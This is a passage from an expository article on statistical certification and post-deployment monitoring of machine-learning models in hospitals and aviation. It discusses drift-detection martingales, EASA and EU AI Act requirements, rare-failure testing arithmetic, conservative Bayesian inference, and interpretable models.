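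This weakens the guarantee, which now sets only a minimum for the average time until a false alarm. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, that minimum is 1/δ steps. With monthly tests, it is 20 months at δ = 5% and 1,000 months at δ = 0.1%, but at 0.1% detecting the rise to 15% takes two months instead of one.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their test on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a 10-percentage-point increase in the error rate as the threshold for harm. Of the distortions they applied, only shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although a person would hardly notice it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes up the same test of running risk and also aims to shorten the wait for a correct alarm.

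### Betting against the absence of change

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) monitors the data instead of the risk. For each new labelled case, it compares the network's error with the errors on earlier cases and calculates a p-value, which is low when the new error is unusually large. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

A conformal martingale is the fortune of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each new p-value. A bet on low values multiplies the money by 1.4 if the p-value is 0.1 and by 0.6 if it is 0.9. If nothing has changed, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. But if errors become so large that the p-values stay around 0.1, the gambler passes $100 after 14 cases.

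The basic version also raises an alarm when a change is harmless or helpful. Prinster and colleagues therefore reweight the earlier cases by an estimated density ratio, so that a mild change in the mix of patients doesn't raise an alarm. A second gambler bets only on the inputs. If both gamblers make money, the patients have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the first makes money, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, and so has f*.

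In tests on three data sets where this relation changed, the weighted method needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm, while the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803 at the same false-alarm rate of 1%. However, the weighted method detects only that something has changed, not that the risk has passed 9.2%. The hospital could therefore use it as an early warning and use the slower method to decide whether the network still meets its certified level.

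(The first four versions of *WATCH* contain an error in the main theorem. The fifth adds a missing condition, which the practical method already satisfied.)

### Labels that arrive late or not at all

Both methods need the true outcomes. If biopsy results take six weeks, every alarm comes at least six weeks late. If the hospital orders biopsies only for patients whom the network flags, it never learns about the ill patients the network missed, so it also has to find out the true outcomes for a random sample of unflagged patients, perhaps through follow-up visits. If the hospital separately monitors a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, it gets only 100 labels a month for that group, and the margin after the first month is 13.6 points.

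The network's warnings can also change the labels. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how doctors act on a warning and prevent the predicted event. If treatment prevents 40 of 100 correctly predicted emergencies, a simple count records 40 false alarms. With sepsis, an alert can instead appear correct because of the response it prompts, since the definition that Wong and colleagues used depends on orders for antibiotics and cultures. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

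Hospitals can monitor some signals without labels. In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs and delayed data gave early warning, while outcome labels came too late. Subasri and colleagues compared the network's outputs over time and detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. But such checks can't detect a change in what a scan means if the scans look the same. Even with labels, the hospital can measure only the total risk, so it can't monitor the vendor's 0.02 directly.

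The absence of an alarm isn't a new certificate either. The tests limit the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of missing a real problem, and a hospital that collects no labels will never get an alarm. To show that the network still performs well, the hospital needs an upper limit on the network's current risk. After four months at an error rate of 8%, the simple method gives an upper limit of 10.7%, which is above the original 9.2%.

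Hospitals have little guidance on these choices. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds wide support for monitoring but no complete standards for what to measure, how often to check or when to act. In one of the reviews it covers, 84% of the frameworks for introducing AI addressed planning, but only 24% addressed improvement after deployment. Each hospital therefore has to decide, before using the network, what level triggers an alarm and whether its doctors take over when one sounds.

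## Certificates as evidence for approval

A hospital has some freedom to set its own standard for a network, but an aircraft manufacturer has much less because an authority must approve any system that affects flight safety. Medical devices also need approval before sale. A vendor's certificate helps with approval only if it provides evidence on a question that the authority asks.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for the kind of bound that learning theory produces. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist people or act under human oversight. Objective LM-04 in the paper reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds."

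The objective concerns the generalization gap (the risk minus the training error), so an excess-risk certificate would not meet it. An upper bound on the gap is more useful for approval because adding it to the training error bounds the total risk.

EASA's example of such a limit uses the VC dimension d of the model class:

gap < √( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

For the hospital's 10,000 scans and δ = 0.05, this is 9 percentage points if d is 10, 55 points if d is 1,000 and 83 points if d is 10,000. For networks with millions of weights, d is far larger still. EASA concludes that bounds for large models are often too large to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. It expects that sharper bounds may arrive, and until then it points applicants to bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity but need a large test set. Under a further objective, LM-14,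 applicants check the bound they promised against test data. So in practice, a developer of a deep network would meet the objective with a held-out test.

EASA also commissioned a project to test the theoretical bounds on aviation tasks. In *MLEAP* (2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues studied speech recognition for air traffic control, damage detection in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They found that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were "inconclusive" for deep ones. They recommended supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulations, conformal prediction and error analysis. Error analysis matters because an inspection system that is right 95% of the time may still be unacceptable if the other 5% includes most of the dangerous damage.

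EASA's requirements were not yet final in 2026. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. According to its terms of reference, this work is based on the 2024 concept paper. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, and took comments until August 12. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. It suggested asking applicants how they verified that a model generalizes, but didn't prescribe a type of bound or a number. The concept papers can already affect individual projects, because EASA applies them through special conditions, as its 2023 roadmap explains.

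### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires providers to declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined beforehand. A test-set bound fits these requirements well, because the provider can fix the largest acceptable error rate in advance and then show that the bound is below it.

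The Act doesn't set an acceptable error rate, though. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) adds that neither article specifies what form the evidence must take. An excess-risk certificate would be weak evidence of accuracy under Article 15, because it doesn't bound the total error rate.

The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. For aviation, the Act instead changes the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act's high-risk requirements.

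The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for statistical evidence in studies of the finished device. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, it recommends testing on data independent of the development data, reporting confidence intervals, and giving results for relevant subgroups. Such guidance is not legally binding, so it has no compliance date like those in the AI Act. FDA guidance from December 2024 explains how a manufacturer can get planned updates authorized in advance by describing the changes, the tests and the criteria for passing them. A certified limit on the change in risk could be one of those criteria. The FDA does not ask for a bound computed from training data in either document.

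### The arithmetic of rare failures

A test on a few hundred or a few thousand cases is often enough for an error rate of a few percent. Catastrophic failures must be far rarer. According to Levy and Perl, the aviation standard for a critical function such as flight control is at most one failure in a billion hours.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np = 3.0, so the 95% upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n:

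| Largest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that long. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. A software update would restart the count unless the developer could show that the earlier hours still applied.

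Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument for life-critical software in 1993. They also rejected the usual shortcut of building several versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours only if their failures were independent. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

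Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a Bayesian calculation. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand and the system then has t failure-free hours, the probability that it runs another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of 1,000 more is 50%, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million.

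Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars had fatal accidents at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

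Computing the bound from training data doesn't avoid the problem. Take the compression bound in its most favourable case, where the network makes no training errors. With a description of ℓ bits, the limit on its failure rate is

(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

With δ = 0.05 and no description, the bound is 3/n, the same as for a test. A 30-byte description, about the size of the correction that Bazinet and colleagues certified, raises it to 169/n. Showing a rate of one in a billion would then take 169 billion training cases, about 56 times as many as a clean test. Most other training-data bounds are even further from showing such a rate, with margins of whole percentage points.

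### Combining operation with prior evidence

For conventional software, aviation relies on development standards such as DO-178 rather than 3 billion hours of testing. DO-178 requires developers to trace each requirement through to the code and its tests. According to Levy and Perl, no recorded commercial crash has resulted from a failure of software certified under this standard. This record supports the approach, but engineers can inspect the logic of such software, whereas a network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of learned weights.

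Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues introduced in 2011, combines design evidence with a record of operation. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When failures are very rare, the result can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. The conservative version requires only a partial statement, such as a probability θ that the rate is at most some very low value ε. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

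Suppose the authority wants to know whether the rate is at most p*, which is higher than ε. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε, because among the very low rates this one makes a failure-free record least likely. It puts the rest just above p*, because a system that barely misses the standard is the one most likely to look safe. After n failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is

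θ e^(−nε) / ( θ e^(−nε) + (1 − θ) e^(−np*) )

The table shows how many failure-free hours are needed for 95% confidence in a rate of at most one in a billion, when ε is one in 10 billion:

| Prior probability that the rate is at most ε | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |
| 95% | none |

Nearly all of the authority's confidence has to come from the prior evidence. If the authority starts at 90%, a million failure-free hours raise its confidence only to 90.01%. Someone who starts at 95% needs no operation at all, so much depends on whether the design evidence justifies that number. A risk bound computed from data can't justify it, because the bound would have to rule out failure rates far too low for the data to reveal.

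The method helps more with less extreme targets. For the self-driving car, a 90% prior probability that the death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. If the hospital wants to show that a serious failure affects at most 1% of patients, and has good reason to be 80% sure that the rate is at most 0.1%, it needs about 170 failure-free cases instead of 300.

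### A proposal for certifying opaque systems

Levy and Perl want to give regulators a numerical test that doesn't require access to a network's weights. In the first stage, an authority decides how often the system may fail and which disturbances it must withstand, such as glare or sensor noise. In the second, the developer shows that the system meets this standard. Levy and Perl use δ for the acceptable failure rate and α for the chance that the certificate is wrong.

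The second stage uses two existing tools. The first, RoMA, examines one input at a time:

1. It makes many randomly disturbed copies of the input, within the limits that the authority set.
2. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest confidence given to any wrong answer.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it applies a Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale, to bring them closer to one.
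4. It uses the normal curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's confidence would cross a chosen threshold.

The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians. It averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

The third and fourth steps don't support Levy and Perl's claim that the tools compute a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the true failure rate. Suppose RoMA makes 1,000 disturbed copies of an image. The network's confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails if that confidence reaches 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the normal curve gives a failure rate of about one in a billion. But suppose one disturbance in 10,000, perhaps glare from a particular angle, makes the network fail. The 1,000 copies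 have a 90% chance of containing no such case, so the scores can look normally distributed while the estimate is too low by a factor of 100,000. Without the assumption of normality, 1,000 copies without a failure support an upper bound no tighter than 0.3%.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that RoMA depends on normality and could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also cite a comparison with exact counting, which divides the space of possible disturbances into regions and calculates the true failure rate. On ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger networks. This is good evidence that RoMA works as an estimator on small networks, but little evidence that it can measure failure rates of one in a billion, for which an error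 of even a thousandth of a percentage point would be far too large.

Another comparison shows that an accurate estimate of a failure rate is not necessarily an upper bound on it. For language models reading text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality test. In two cases, RoMA still estimated the share of disturbances the model withstood as 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. Both estimates are close, but the second is slightly too high and therefore understates the failure rate.

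The case study is an automatic emergency braking system that must detect pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. Levy and Perl set the limit at one failure in a billion hours and divide it among the three disturbances according to how often each occurs. They describe how the test would run and what would follow from a pass or a failure, but they report no measured failure rate. They call the case study a proof of concept and leave a test on a real system to future work.

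Their method couldn't certify that limit in practice. To reduce Hoeffding's margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. With 10,000 images, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that each of RoMA's estimates is exact. The limit is per hour of driving, but the test measures failures per disturbed image, and a camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour.

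The test also leaves out errors on undisturbed images, because gRoMA uses only images that the network classified correctly before any disturbance. A braking system that fails to detect 5% of pedestrians in clear weather could therefore get a perfect score.

The first stage is still worth keeping because it requires an authority to state publicly how much risk it accepts, and it prevents a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the result. For a moderate limit such as 5%, the authority could replace RoMA with an exact test-set bound on freshly collected cases, including disturbed ones. This bound wouldn't require the scores to follow any particular distribution, and it would count every kind of mistake.

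### A bound inside a safety case

Because no single test can establish safety, engineers often write a safety case. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, describes this kind of structured argument as linking claims such as "the system is safe" to evidence, assumptions and reasons. A risk bound can support one of those claims. For the hospital's network, part of the case might look like this:

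| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network misses at most 5% of ill patients | Test-set bound from fresh scans |
| The hospital runs the same network that it tested | Version records and a comparison of outputs |
| New patients resemble the tested ones | Input checks and monitoring |
| A radiologist catches most of the network's misses | A trial of the radiologist and network together |
| Care continues if the network fails | A tested fallback procedure |

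The fourth claim shows why separate bounds are not enough. Suppose the network misses 5% of ill patients and a radiologist working alone misses 10%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 0.5%. But if the same scans are difficult for both, the radiologist might miss every patient that the network misses, and the combined rate would be 5%, so the hospital has to measure joint misses directly. If both miss 20 of 2,000 ill patients in a trial, the exact 95% upper limit on the joint rate is about 1.5%.

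The trial should also let the radiologist see the network's answer, as in normal work, because people may accept a confident wrong answer they would have caught alone. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and Levy and Perl cite research showing that people who oversee fast automated systems tend to trust them too much.

Aviation systems with backups face the same problem. Suppose a conventional backup fails at most once in every million network failures. The network then needs to reach only one failure per 1,000 hours for the combined system to meet the limit of one failure per billion hours, and 3,000 failure-free hours can show that. But nobody can test the one-in-a-million figure directly, because that would take about 3 million network failures. The evidence for it has to come from the design, and that evidence is more convincing for a simple backup that uses different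 sensors than for a second network trained on the same data.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, includes generalization guarantees in this kind of assessment, along with checks that inputs resemble the development data and tracking, which follows an object through successive images. Tracking can make up for a miss in a single image, but repeated misses are rarely independent. If a camera system misses another aircraft in 1% of images, the chance of missing it five times in a row would be one in 10 billion if the errors were independent, but could be close to 1% if the aircraft is hard to see against a particular cloud.

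EASA asks for less evidence about a network the more completely something else checks it. The agency says an AI tool used by an approved organization may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A hospital could apply the same principle by having a radiologist read every scan before seeing the network's answer. The certificate would then matter less, but the network would save the radiologist little time.

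A hospital that buys its network as an online service may not be able to get design evidence. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, recommends that such buyers concentrate on testing the complete application, where they can observe its effects. Such testing works for common errors, but a claim about very rare failures requires prior evidence that the buyer still lacks.

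### The argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An interpretable model is one a person can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a score with a few whole-number weights. Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. A model with three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

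Part of the argument is that an explanation added afterwards may not match what the opaque model does. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested this by turning each explanation into one curve per input and adding up the curves to rebuild the model's predictions. The best of four common methods, SHAP, reproduced about 80% of the variation in the models' predictions, and another, LIME, reproduced 54%. An official who relied on such an explanation would miss part of how the model works.

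Inspection can also reveal faults that no risk bound would detect. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals had given those patients intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A test on held-out records would have confirmed the pattern, and a certificate would have counted the predictions as accurate. But a hospital that sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would have put them in danger. The researchers found the problem because they could read the model's rules.

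Interpretable models are also easier to certify. A score with ten whole-number weights between −5 and 5 has 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, possible versions. With 10,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the classical correction for choosing among them adds a margin of 3.7 percentage points to the training error rate. The hospital could therefore get a useful limit on the error rate from the training data alone, which is rarely possible for a deep network.

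The strongest objection is that interpretable models may be less accurate. Across 13 real data sets, Selbæk and Hammer found an average AUC of 0.917 for four kinds of opaque model and 0.900 for an interpretable one, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The opaque models ranked about 17 more pairs of cases correctly per 1,000. A simple linear model reached 0.883. Selbæk and Hammer were comparing explanation methods, not testing Rudin's argument, and an average over four kinds of opaque model may understate the accuracy of the best one for a particular task. The data sets were also all tables of named features, whereas a radiologist's scan has no such features until somebody extracts them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against classical interpretable models when relationships are highly nonlinear or involve complex interactions.

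A small difference in AUC can matter less than the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) favours a model with an AUC of 0.71 and accurate probabilities over one with an AUC of 0.73 that overstates every risk by 15 percentage points. A hospital that orders a biopsy whenever the predicted risk passes 10% would have good reason to agree, because the overstated risks would all exceed 10% and every patient would get a biopsy.

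Interpretable models can also lose accuracy mainly on a limited group of cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies decisions about donated kidneys and compares interpretable rules with XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The rules were almost as accurate as XGBoost where two interpretable models both certified the decision. Most of the rules' extra errors came from kidneys that only one model certified, and these were hard for XGBoost too. The system passes unresolved cases to XGBoost. An authority could therefore approve the rules after inspecting and testing them, and require separate evidence for the smaller set of cases that XGBoost decides.
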